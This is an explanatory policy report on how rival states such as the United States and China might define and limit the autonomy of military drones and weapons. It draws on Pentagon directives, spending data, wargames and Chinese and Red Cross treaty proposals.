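# Agreements Between Rival States to Limit the Autonomy of Military Systems

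## What would an agreement on military autonomy limit?

Armed forces increasingly use machines to find targets, recognise them, steer weapons onto them and, in some systems, choose what to hit. An agreement on military autonomy would commit states to keeping some of those tasks with people. Its most obvious use is between rivals such as the United States and China. Each may prefer that its own officers decide what to attack but still hand the decision to software, for fear that the other will do so first and react faster.

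The two sides would need to specify which kinds of autonomy they were limiting, because the term covers everything from autopilots, which need no treaty, to weapons that choose their own targets.

### One drone, from launch to strike

Both armies in Ukraine use small drones that carry an explosive charge. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimates that a single hit now takes a crew of three to six. The crew includes a pilot for each drone in the group, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the charge and a commander who decides on the attack.

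The search for a target begins after launch. A pilot can fly the drone over a video link, or software can take over some or all of the navigation. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the link, and most drones that lose it crash or drift away. Much of the military appeal of autonomy comes from this problem, since jamming is much less of a threat to a drone that can finish the job on its own.

Once something appears on the camera, someone has to identify it. Software can do this by comparing the image with patterns it has learned from earlier ones, and automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine. People also misidentify targets. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire on what proved to be the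 wrong place, and two Rangers were hurt. Ramos concludes that software may inform a soldier in close combat but must never make the decision, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. The episode supports using software to inform soldiers more than it supports barring software from deciding, because a human made the mistake and software that flagged contradictions might have prevented it. His case for human judgment rests instead on the claim that software cannot read intent, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing or planting a bomb.

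Deciding whether to attack a target is a separate step from identifying it. A commander may pick out one vehicle on a screen, or may give the software a rule before launch, such as to attack any tank of a certain model within a certain area, and the drone then applies that rule to whatever it encounters. In the second case, the commander has still made a decision, but has not seen the target and may not know whether the drone will hit anything.

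Machine help is least controversial during the attack itself. Homing missiles have long steered themselves onto targets that a person picked. But until the last moment, someone may want to abort because civilians have come into view or the targeted vehicle turns out to be friendly. Aborting requires a working link to the drone and enough time to use it. Without both, only the drone's own programming can stop the attack.

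It is unclear whether any drone already does all of this alone. CSIS says in one passage that nobody has fielded such a system and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but in another it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

### Which drones count as autonomous

A widely used definition comes from the US Department of Defense. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". To engage a target is to attack it. The department first issued the directive in 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the January 2023 revision did not change this definition.

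The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

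Under that wording, a weapon's classification depends only on who or what chooses the target. If a person does, the Department of Defense classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, even if a machine finds, tracks and identifies the candidates, times the shot and homes in. The person may choose one vehicle or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if a commander sends it against a particular column of tanks, and autonomous if the commander sends it against any tank of a given model, although it may fly the same route and hit the same tank in both cases.

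Soldiers and diplomats often talk about a loop, meaning the cycle from seeing a target to attacking it. A human *in* the loop must approve each attack. A human *on* the loop watches and can stop an attack, which otherwise goes ahead. A human *out of* the loop can neither approve nor stop an attack.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person or machine | Usually machine | Machine |
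| Identification | Person, or machine with a person checking | Machine | Machine |
| Target choice | Person approves each attack | Machine | Machine, under rules a person set earlier |
| Attack | Person or machine | Machine | Machine |
| Abort | Person, while the link holds | Person, while the link holds | Only the machine's own programming |

The directive classifies weapons under the middle arrangement as "operator-supervised." They still meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon because they attack unless someone intervenes.

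American policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. The 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor used the phrase "human in the loop", as CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 version requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify how much is appropriate. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

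Other governments need not accept any of these terms. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Just Security, an online forum on law and security, published a warning that even the American debate routinely confuses the categories. Engineers also grade autonomy on scales with several levels, so negotiators would have to decide which levels to limit.

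A drone can also be officially classed as semi-autonomous while software elsewhere makes most of the decisions. A decision-support system, which proposes targets or actions for a human to approve, may run in a headquarters hundreds of kilometres from the drone. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it probably does not cover much of this software. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools to identify targets automatically and to improve tactical decisions. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project once it was in use.

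A person who approves what the software proposes is in the loop, but may not be deciding very much. An officer can check a proposed target against other evidence if given an hour, but can do little except agree if given ten seconds with two hundred more proposals waiting. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to secure control over decisions that AI has shaped.

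For this reason CSIS proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets alone, including the software that commands the drones. The proposal is part of a plan to field such software faster, but the definition matters just as much to states that want to limit the software. If an agreement covered only the drones, either side could have software at headquarters choose the targets without violating the agreement's terms.

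### What the two sides could promise

Two states that want to restrain drones like this one could limit how many each may have, to ten thousand, for example. That limit is easy to state, but hand-flown drones would count the same as drones that choose their own targets.

Rival states could limit the features of their weapons, by agreeing that no drone will carry software able to choose targets, or that every drone will have a link through which a person can stop it. Or they could limit only how weapons are used, for example by banning autonomous attacks on people or near the other side's nuclear forces. A state under a limit on use may still own the capability and train with it, so it could break the agreement within hours. A promise to keep a human in the loop limits both features and use, because it requires a weapon that waits for approval and a crew that thinks before giving it.

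The two sides must separately decide how firmly to bind themselves. A treaty has legal force and usually contains procedures for checking compliance and for withdrawal, but it can take years to negotiate and ratify. A political promise is a public commitment without legal force. Leaders can make one in a day, and their successors can drop it just as quickly. The understanding on human control that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after talks with China in November 2026 is at most a promise of this kind. Under tacit restraint, each side holds back as long as it sees the other doing so, without stating any commitment. Because nothing is written down, the two sides may have different limits in mind and find out only when one crosses the other's.

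A state's own policy is weaker than any of these. Directive 3000.09 is an internal Department of Defense instruction. As Human Rights Watch pointed out, it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The White House now wants the directive reviewed yearly. China may find it somewhat reassuring, but China has no claim on the United States if the text changes.

### Why enemies would agree at all

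In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for an old problem between states. One state takes steps to make itself safer, those steps make its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Both can end up worse off even though neither wanted to attack.

A state might program its drones to choose their own targets because its enemy keeps jamming their links to human operators, and regard this as repairing a weakness. Its rival sees thousands of drones that can now attack without human approval. It cannot tell from outside whether they are for defence or for a surprise attack, so the safe course is to do the same.

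American officials reason along these lines in public. The White House justified faster adoption in NSPM-11 partly by claiming that competitors were using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gave no example. In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth predicted that "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and said that moving too slowly was the greater risk. These statements do not establish what competitors are doing, but in this dilemma a suspicion is enough to start the cycle.

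An agreement to limit military autonomy has to appeal to states that remain enemies. The classic account of arms control between enemies is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote while the United States and the Soviet Union were building nuclear missiles against each other. They started from the fact that enemies share some interests, most plainly in avoiding a war that neither wants. They saw arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. In their view it didn't have to mean disarmament, because an agreement could cut forces, enlarge some of them or change how states deploy them.

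For autonomy, the first aim is probably the most important. Two automated forces near each other could start firing because of a sensor error before any officer had checked the data. Requiring a person to approve the first shot would give officers some time to catch the error.

The second aim is less clear-cut. People who can call off an attack can keep a clash from growing. But the White House also maintains that AI reduces harm to civilians by making precise operations possible, and that may be true for some weapons.

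The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts the budget request for fiscal year 2027 at roughly $54 billion. An agreement on whether a person or a machine chooses targets would save only part of that money, because the Pentagon could still buy the drones.

### A limit on software and procedure

The best-known arms control treaties limit countable objects, such as missile silos and warships, which take a long time to build and are hard to mistake for something else. Autonomy, however, depends on a weapon's software and the procedure its crew follows. Two drones can have identical hardware even if only one is programmed to wait for a person's approval.

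The Department of Defense already accounts for software-controlled autonomy in its own rules. Some weapons have both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode. If engineers substantially change the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon, it may need another senior review, as a new weapon would, even if it looks the same from the outside. The department also requires tests to confirm that developers can reprogram the autonomy software quickly, which is a sensible safety measure because faults may need urgent correction. But quick reprogramming also means that a rival's assessment of what the weapon can do may soon be out of date.

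Crew procedure is even harder to define precisely. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The department counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it likely the seeker will see only the chosen targets when it switches on. If a crew fires the same missile carelessly into a crowded area, the missile may in effect pick its own target, with no change to its hardware or code. A limit on autonomy would therefore have to cover how crews use these missiles, as well as software that neither side will readily show the other.

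## Is there an arms race in military autonomy, and what harm would it do?

Limits on software and crew procedure would be hard to negotiate, and rivals have little reason to try unless competition is pushing them towards something both would regret. Hegseth and other American officials describe the competition in military autonomy as a race. Scholars of war use "arms race" more narrowly, for cases in which each side's arming makes the other arm abnormally fast, and it is less obvious that this competition qualifies.

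### Spending in Washington and Beijing

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military AI did not qualify as an arms race. He used a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at once. The growth must come from the rivalry, not domestic politics, and the states must have roughly comparable strength and closely linked defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, which can reach 20 or 25 percent.

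Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and rivalry, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that American military spending on AI research was $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget, though that figure is now badly out of date. Scharre also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. That objection is weaker for autonomous weapons, which have no civilian use.

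DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. A year earlier it had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put at 42 percent above the previous year's budget. Both increases far exceed Wallace's threshold.

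Part of the apparent growth in Pentagon spending on autonomy comes from changes in what is counted. The two figures behind the apparent fourfold rise cover different categories, since the later one includes logistics. A Pentagon official also told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the new request brings together all spending on uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance, so regrouping explains part of the huge rise planned for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group has already absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

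Congress also has to provide the money. The administration wants $350 billion of the total through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, and most of the autonomous warfare group's money depends on that bill. Without it, the defence budget would grow by about 9 percent before inflation, just under Wallace's threshold, so by this test the United States is racing only if the bill passes. Senators who control spending were already doubtful in June, as Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’*. Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion for drones through reconciliation in mid-October, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

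If the bill fails, the Pentagon may buy the drones anyway. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it could cut costly traditional weapons to pay for them (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Spending on autonomous weapons could then rise sharply while the total barely changed. Wallace's test measures total spending, so it would miss the change.

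Spending figures can also understate growth in the number of weapons when prices fall. The Pentagon's plan for small attack drones starts with 30,000 at $5,000 each and rises to 150,000 at $2,300 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. That is five times as many drones for 2.3 times the money. The plan also doesn't state how many of the drones can choose their own targets, so every drone in a large fleet could still have a human pilot.

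The Chinese side is much harder to assess. China announced a 7.2 percent rise in its defence budget for 2025, the third consecutive year at that rate. That is faster than Wallace's normal range but too slow to count as an arms race. Many outside analysts think China's true spending is higher than the official figure, and China publishes no total for autonomous systems. Its military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines, which showed that China was building such machines but not how many it had or how much they could do without a person.

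By Wallace's definition, an arms race requires two states to speed up their military build-ups at the same time, each because of the other. The United States is planning a large build-up, partly with China in mind, but without Chinese figures nobody can show that each country is responding to the other. An arms race is plausible, but the public evidence does not yet establish one.

Whether states are in an arms race matters less than it might seem, because competition can harm them even when they aren't spending at an abnormal rate. Scharre thought the security dilemma described military AI better than an arms race did. His example was poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French progress, and soldiers on both sides suffered without either army gaining much.

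### How both sides could end up faster and neither ahead

To see how the competition works, suppose two navies have uncrewed boats patrolling within range of each other. On each side, the software takes five seconds to detect a threat and aim, and an officer then takes sixty seconds to check the evidence and approve the shot. These times are invented.

| Stage | Side A fires after | Side B fires after | A's lead | Time for a person to catch an error |
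|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the officer | 65 seconds | 65 seconds | None | 60 seconds on each side |
| A removes the officer | 5 seconds | 65 seconds | 60 seconds | None for A, 60 seconds for B |
| B does the same | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | None | None on either side |

Once A stops requiring an officer's approval to fire, B is at a disadvantage if it keeps that requirement. B may have preferred human approval, but its boats could now come under fire before its officer has finished checking the screen. If B also drops the requirement, A loses its lead and the two sides are as evenly matched as before. But both have lost the minute in which an officer might have noticed that an apparent threat was a fishing boat.

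In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves faster than humans can make decisions, and some Americans call a similar prospect "hyperwar".

The argument depends on how often a short delay matters in combat. Armed forces already let machines shoot down missiles aimed at ships and bases, because people react too slowly. An officer ordering an attack on a bridge has time to check the target first, because the bridge won't move. Scharre worries that machine control could spread from close defence to much more of a war. This seems most likely where two drone forces meet and the first to fire destroys the other. But commanders also have reasons to resist. They want control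 over their own forces, and Scharre expected people and machines together to make better decisions than machines alone.

Something similar has already happened in financial markets, where traders automated to beat one another by milliseconds. This contributed to "flash crashes", sudden price collapses too fast for people to react to. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that stop trading when prices move too quickly. No regulator can impose a pause on two rival navies, so they would have to agree on one themselves. A rule that a person must approve the first shot would serve much the same purpose as a circuit breaker.

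Competition can also lead armed forces to spend less time testing a weapon. Schedule pressure had this effect on the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, and the Osprey faced no imminent foreign competitor. Fear of a rival could plausibly do more harm than an ordinary deadline, especially with machine-learning software, which can fail in ways that are harder to predict.

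### Jamming rewards drones that need no link

Armies in Ukraine want autonomy mainly because of jamming. Most of the autonomy that has appeared there has little to do with speeding up decisions.

Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, according to Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, who emphasised the role of Russian electronic warfare. By 2025 some drones carried software that could guide them through the last part of an attack. In a CSIS paper that March, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this software raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates an army needs five to ten drones for each hit without the software, and one or two with it. These are wartime estimates rather than results from controlled trials, but an army would find even half that improvement hard to turn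 down.

The software behind this gain mostly steers a drone to a target that a pilot has already chosen, which makes the drone semi-autonomous by the American definition. Bondar's figures are therefore strong evidence that armies want drones that can finish an attack alone, but much weaker evidence that they need drones that can pick the target.

Russia and Ukraine both also counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long. Radio jammers don't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps full control until impact. The spool adds weight, the cable can snag, and its length limits the drone's range. Still, the widespread use of these drones shows that autonomy is not the only way to deal with jamming.

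Jamming does encourage militaries to let machines choose targets when it cuts the link before an operator has found one. A drone searching for missile launchers far behind the front is too distant for a cable and may have no working radio. It can return, crash, or attack whatever matches a description loaded before launch. In the Pacific war that American planners are preparing for, long distances and heavy jamming would make this problem more common than it is for a Ukrainian crew attacking a trench five kilometres away.

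Jamming is the harder of the two pressures for an agreement to remove. If state A automates only because state B might, a promise that both believe removes the reason. But A's drones lose their links because B jams them, and B will go on jamming whatever the two have promised about autonomy. If a limit banned all self-guidance, each side would lose many drones to jamming. Losses would be much lower if the limit allowed a drone to finish an attack on a target a person had picked.

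### Fear of losing quickly

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first or faster in a crisis. The worry is that autonomous weapons could weaken it even when both governments want to avoid war.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer imagined two swarms of armed drones operating close together. Each would have to react to the other almost at once, since a swarm that waited might not survive. If the software mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, the swarms could start firing at each other. Each side can test its own software, but not how that software will interact with the other side's, because both keep their programs secret.

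Michael Horowitz, in *When Speed Kills* (2019), also examined how faster weapons and weaker human control might affect deterrence. Much depends on what leaders expect, because a government that thinks it could lose a machine-speed war within hours has a reason to strike first or to give its forces advance permission to fire.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a later article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that this fear could also affect nuclear strategy. Leaders who expect a very rapid conventional defeat may adopt "launch on warning", firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. They may also let local commanders launch without fresh orders. Both steps leave less time to discover a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov,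 judged it a malfunction. He might not have caught the error if he had learned to trust the computer or had been left out of the process.

The same article gives good reasons for doubt. Armed forces want weapons that work and they test them, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a war escalates. Some warnings about AI assume that governments will ignore all this. According to the article, much depends on how confident a state is that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state has little reason to take risks with automation, while an insecure one has more. Large numbers of conventional drones able to track mobile missile launchers or submarines could erode that confidence, even if no computer ever controlled a nuclear weapon.

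A recent near miss between the United States and China involved a chatbot rather than an autonomous weapon. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) recounts that officials cancelled the operation after finding that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. The story rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. One said the report "almost started a war", which may overstate the danger, since boarding a ship does not have to lead to war.

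As Biddle (2026) pointed out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, the mistake happened under direct human supervision. An agreement that only required a person in the loop would not have prevented it. But the people involved had time to check before anyone boarded the ship, and a competition in speed would remove that time.

### Wargames

Nobody has observed a war between two heavily automated forces, so researchers use wargames, in which people play out a crisis under set rules. The best-known early example is in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Players had both crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how autonomous their systems were.

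Players in a RAND wargame switched systems to greater autonomy to signal resolve, much as a government might put troops on alert. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

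This exercise was exploratory and predates the current generation of AI, and it cannot establish how likely such escalation is. It did reveal a danger that the simple argument about speed leaves out. If leaders use greater autonomy to signal resolve, they may increase it at the most dangerous time, when the other side's systems are also set to react to slight provocation.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticised earlier games of this kind as "designed more for gaining perspective than for evaluating strategy". Its own game was meant to be closer to an experiment. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played a fictional nuclear state, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups with the same scenario and forces. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities,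 while the other did not know them.

Purple followed a script unknown to the players, moving over three rounds from a crisis to limited strikes and then to attacks on Green's own bases and warning radars. In the opening crisis, players chose from 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military responses. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices, and more than 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of response. The group without information about Purple's AI put more effort into diplomacy and wanted both sides to understand each other's systems better.

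The game's design does not justify CSIS's use of the result as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. With 29 players, the game could easily have missed a moderate effect. More importantly, it varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but people made every decision and had time to talk. It therefore tested whether uncertainty about AI makes officials reckless, not what happens when two automated forces react to each other in seconds.

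A less aggressive machine does not necessarily make war less likely. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compared an AI-led US National Security Council with a human one in a pair of games. The human council acted more aggressively early on. It sent ships under escort through a Chinese blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. China backed down in that game, but invaded when it faced the more cautious AI council. One pair of games cannot show that caution caused the invasion.

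These wargames covered different questions, and most ran only once or twice. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for games with controlled variables, calibrated AI players, and enough runs for statistical analysis. Until researchers run such games with autonomous weapons on both sides, the existing ones are more useful for suggesting ways a crisis could go wrong than for estimating how likely that is.

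### Fewer deaths, and perhaps fewer mistakes

Autonomous systems could plausibly make crises safer. When a drone is destroyed, no crew member is killed or captured, so leaders may find it easier not to retaliate. A state can also send a drone to investigate something without risking a crew.

Machines may also make fewer mistakes. They do not panic or tire, and Ramos's experience in Afghanistan showed how easily several trained people can agree on the wrong target. If software misidentifies half as many targets as soldiers do, keeping soldiers in charge will lead to more deaths. But the risk also depends on how many weapons make the same error at once. A flaw in shared software could make a thousand drones commit the same error on the same morning, doing more harm than one frightened soldier could with a single weapon, and a rival would have trouble believing that it was an accident.

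The claim about provocation has had at least one serious test. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone worth well over $100 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets, then cancelled them shortly before they were due. He said he had heard that the strikes might kill about 150 people, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead, and soon added sanctions.

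Trump's explanation is good evidence that the absence of a crew mattered. An Iranian commander said that a crewed American aircraft with about 35 people aboard had been flying nearby and that Iran had chosen not to fire on it. If so, both sides treated shooting down an uncrewed aircraft as less serious than shooting down a crewed one. Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed and, after a crowd attacked its embassy in Baghdad, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Much else had changed by then, so the contrast between the two American responses is only suggestive.

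However, Iran may have fired partly because nobody was aboard. If so, using an uncrewed aircraft made the response milder but the attack more likely. Many more such incidents could occur in a region full of drones, and each would carry some risk that a leader would not call off the strike.

The Global Hawk was uncrewed, but it was not an autonomous weapon. It could not shoot back, and people decided how to respond to its loss. Trump had hours to ask how many Iranians a strike would kill and to change his mind. If the drone had been part of an armed swarm with orders to defend itself, the two sides might have been exchanging fire before he knew anything had happened.

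## Can a level of autonomy be defined well enough to limit?

Two governments that want a person to decide before their swarms open fire must specify how much the machines may do alone. The simplest way is to use a number, and engineers have rated automation on numbered scales since the 1970s.

### From ten levels to four functions

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published the best-known scale of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They worked on deep-sea robots, whose link to the surface is too slow for a person to steer every movement. Their ten levels describe how a person and a computer share one decision.

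| Level | The computer | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only carries out a finished decision | Decides everything |
| 2 | Lists options | Chooses |
| 3 | Lists options and recommends one | Chooses, and may ignore the advice |
| 4 | Picks one action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Picks an action and carries it out on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Picks an action and carries it out after a delay | Can stop it in time |
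| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its program calls for it | May never hear |
| 10 | Settles whether to act and whether to report | Has no part |

A human in the loop corresponds to level 5 or below, a human on the loop to level 6, and a human out of the loop to anything higher. It therefore seems that a treaty could use "no weapon above level 5" as its limit.

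The scale gives a Ukrainian attack drone several levels at once, because its tasks are automated to different degrees. The autopilot keeps the drone level without human approval, which puts flying at level 7 or higher. The recognition software that highlights a vehicle and recommends it as a target is at level 3. The pilot's approval of the attack is level 5, and the drone then steers itself through the last seconds at level 7 or higher. If negotiators rated each weapon by its most automated task, the limit would ban every homing missile. If they averaged the tasks, a state could let a machine choose targets freely and offset that by having a pilot fly the approach by hand.

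Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens solved much of this problem in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each function its own level of automation. Their main example was air traffic control. They also warned that people who work with highly automated decisions can become complacent, lose track of the situation and lose their skills.

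With four ratings, two states could cap only the choice of action at level 5 and leave navigation, recognition and homing unrestricted. This is a much better limit, but it has a gap. Software that sorts through a thousand vehicles and flags one as hostile has done most of the choosing, yet much of that work would count as analysis under the model. If an officer then approves the flagged vehicle as a target, the weapon stays at level 5.

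### The Defense Science Board's objection

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, wanted to drop levels of autonomy altogether. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), it argued that the levels had confused developers and were often counterproductive. A system performs many functions at once, which may be at different levels, and the mix changes during a mission. The board also thought that levels drew attention to the computer, when performance depends on how the computer and its operators work together. It regarded no system as fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. It proposed that designers instead work out which people, from the crew up to the commander, handle which decisions, how that changes over the mission, and what is given up by automating.

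This is good advice for designers, and it is a decisive objection to any treaty that assigns a whole weapon a single level of autonomy. It is a much weaker objection to a limit on one function at one moment, such as the choice of target just before an attack. A treaty doesn't have to describe a system well enough to build it, just as a speed limit is useful even though it leaves out nearly everything about good driving.

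The point about people and computers working together is harder to answer. Level 5 includes both an operator who has ten minutes and a clear picture and one who has ten seconds and a blurred picture. Even a limit on a single function therefore needs terms covering the operator's time and information.

### What a treaty could limit without a scale

Negotiators could name the functions that a person must perform. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) describes an attack as a sequence of actions, several of which armed forces have automated over time. A treaty could let machines do everything in that sequence except choose the target. Drones that finish an attack on a target the pilot picked would remain legal.

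States could also limit what a machine may choose to attack, most obviously by allowing attacks on objects but not on people. Software can recognise a warship or an active radar more easily than it can recognise a soldier who is trying to surrender. But a ban on attacking people would not stop two navies' uncrewed boats from firing on each other within five seconds.

Some decisions are so serious that states might reserve them for humans, whatever the weapon. The clearest case is the use of nuclear weapons. A draft resolution before the UN General Assembly in 2025 dealt with the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. States might also reserve the decision to fire first on another nuclear power in peacetime. Rules like these are short and aim at the worst outcomes, but they would not limit autonomous weapons in conventional fighting once a war had started.

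American policy already limits area and duration. Under Directive 3000.09, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) described it, a weapon must keep to the area and other constraints its commander intended, or else break off or seek further input from the operator. The weapon can still choose targets freely within the area, so how much these limits achieve depends on where the area is. An area ten kilometres square, open for an hour, may contain one ship in mid-ocean or thousands of people in a town.

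The loosest approach is to require human judgment and let each state decide how to apply it. In March 2026, the American delegation in Geneva reportedly proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgment and care". At a September meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted human control but said that states should decide its forms and methods themselves. Wording this loose can fit any weapon, so it rules out almost nothing in particular.

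### The Chinese, Red Cross and UN texts

China has endorsed a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons since at least 2018, so a lot depends on which weapons it means. China (2022) proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. It gave five marks of an unacceptable weapon:

- It carries a lethal charge.
- No human intervenes at any time during its task.
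- Nobody can stop it after activation.
- It kills regardless of conditions or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes nearly the same five characteristics from 2018. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, which covers UN disarmament talks, China put them forward "as a package". If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a state could escape the ban by fitting an off switch or loading a list of permitted targets. Read this way, the Chinese text bans hardly anything that an army is likely to buy, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks and few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop or aim.

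The weapons China considers acceptable are always under human control, and people can suspend them at any time. Many weapons fit neither category, such as a drone that hunts tanks on its own and cannot be recalled, but does not attack ambulances. China could close the gap by banning any lethal weapon that has one of the other four marks. That ban would be too broad, because it would include the many ordinary homing missiles that cannot be stopped after launch.

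The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions, wants to limit what autonomous weapons can target. Its August working paper (ICRC, 2026) asked for a ban on those "designed or used to target humans directly". All others could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, whose military character does not depend on how they are used. A school becomes a lawful target only if the enemy uses it for a purpose such as a headquarters, so an autonomous weapon could never select one under this rule. In December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel systems. Since 2021 the ICRC has also wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

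These rules would protect many people, but they would permit most of what worries the American and Chinese militaries about each other. An autonomous missile could pick out a destroyer with three hundred sailors aboard, because its target would be the ship and not the people. Two swarms could destroy each other faster than people could react. The ICRC is trying to protect people in war, and a rule that does this well may do little to stop a crisis from becoming a war.

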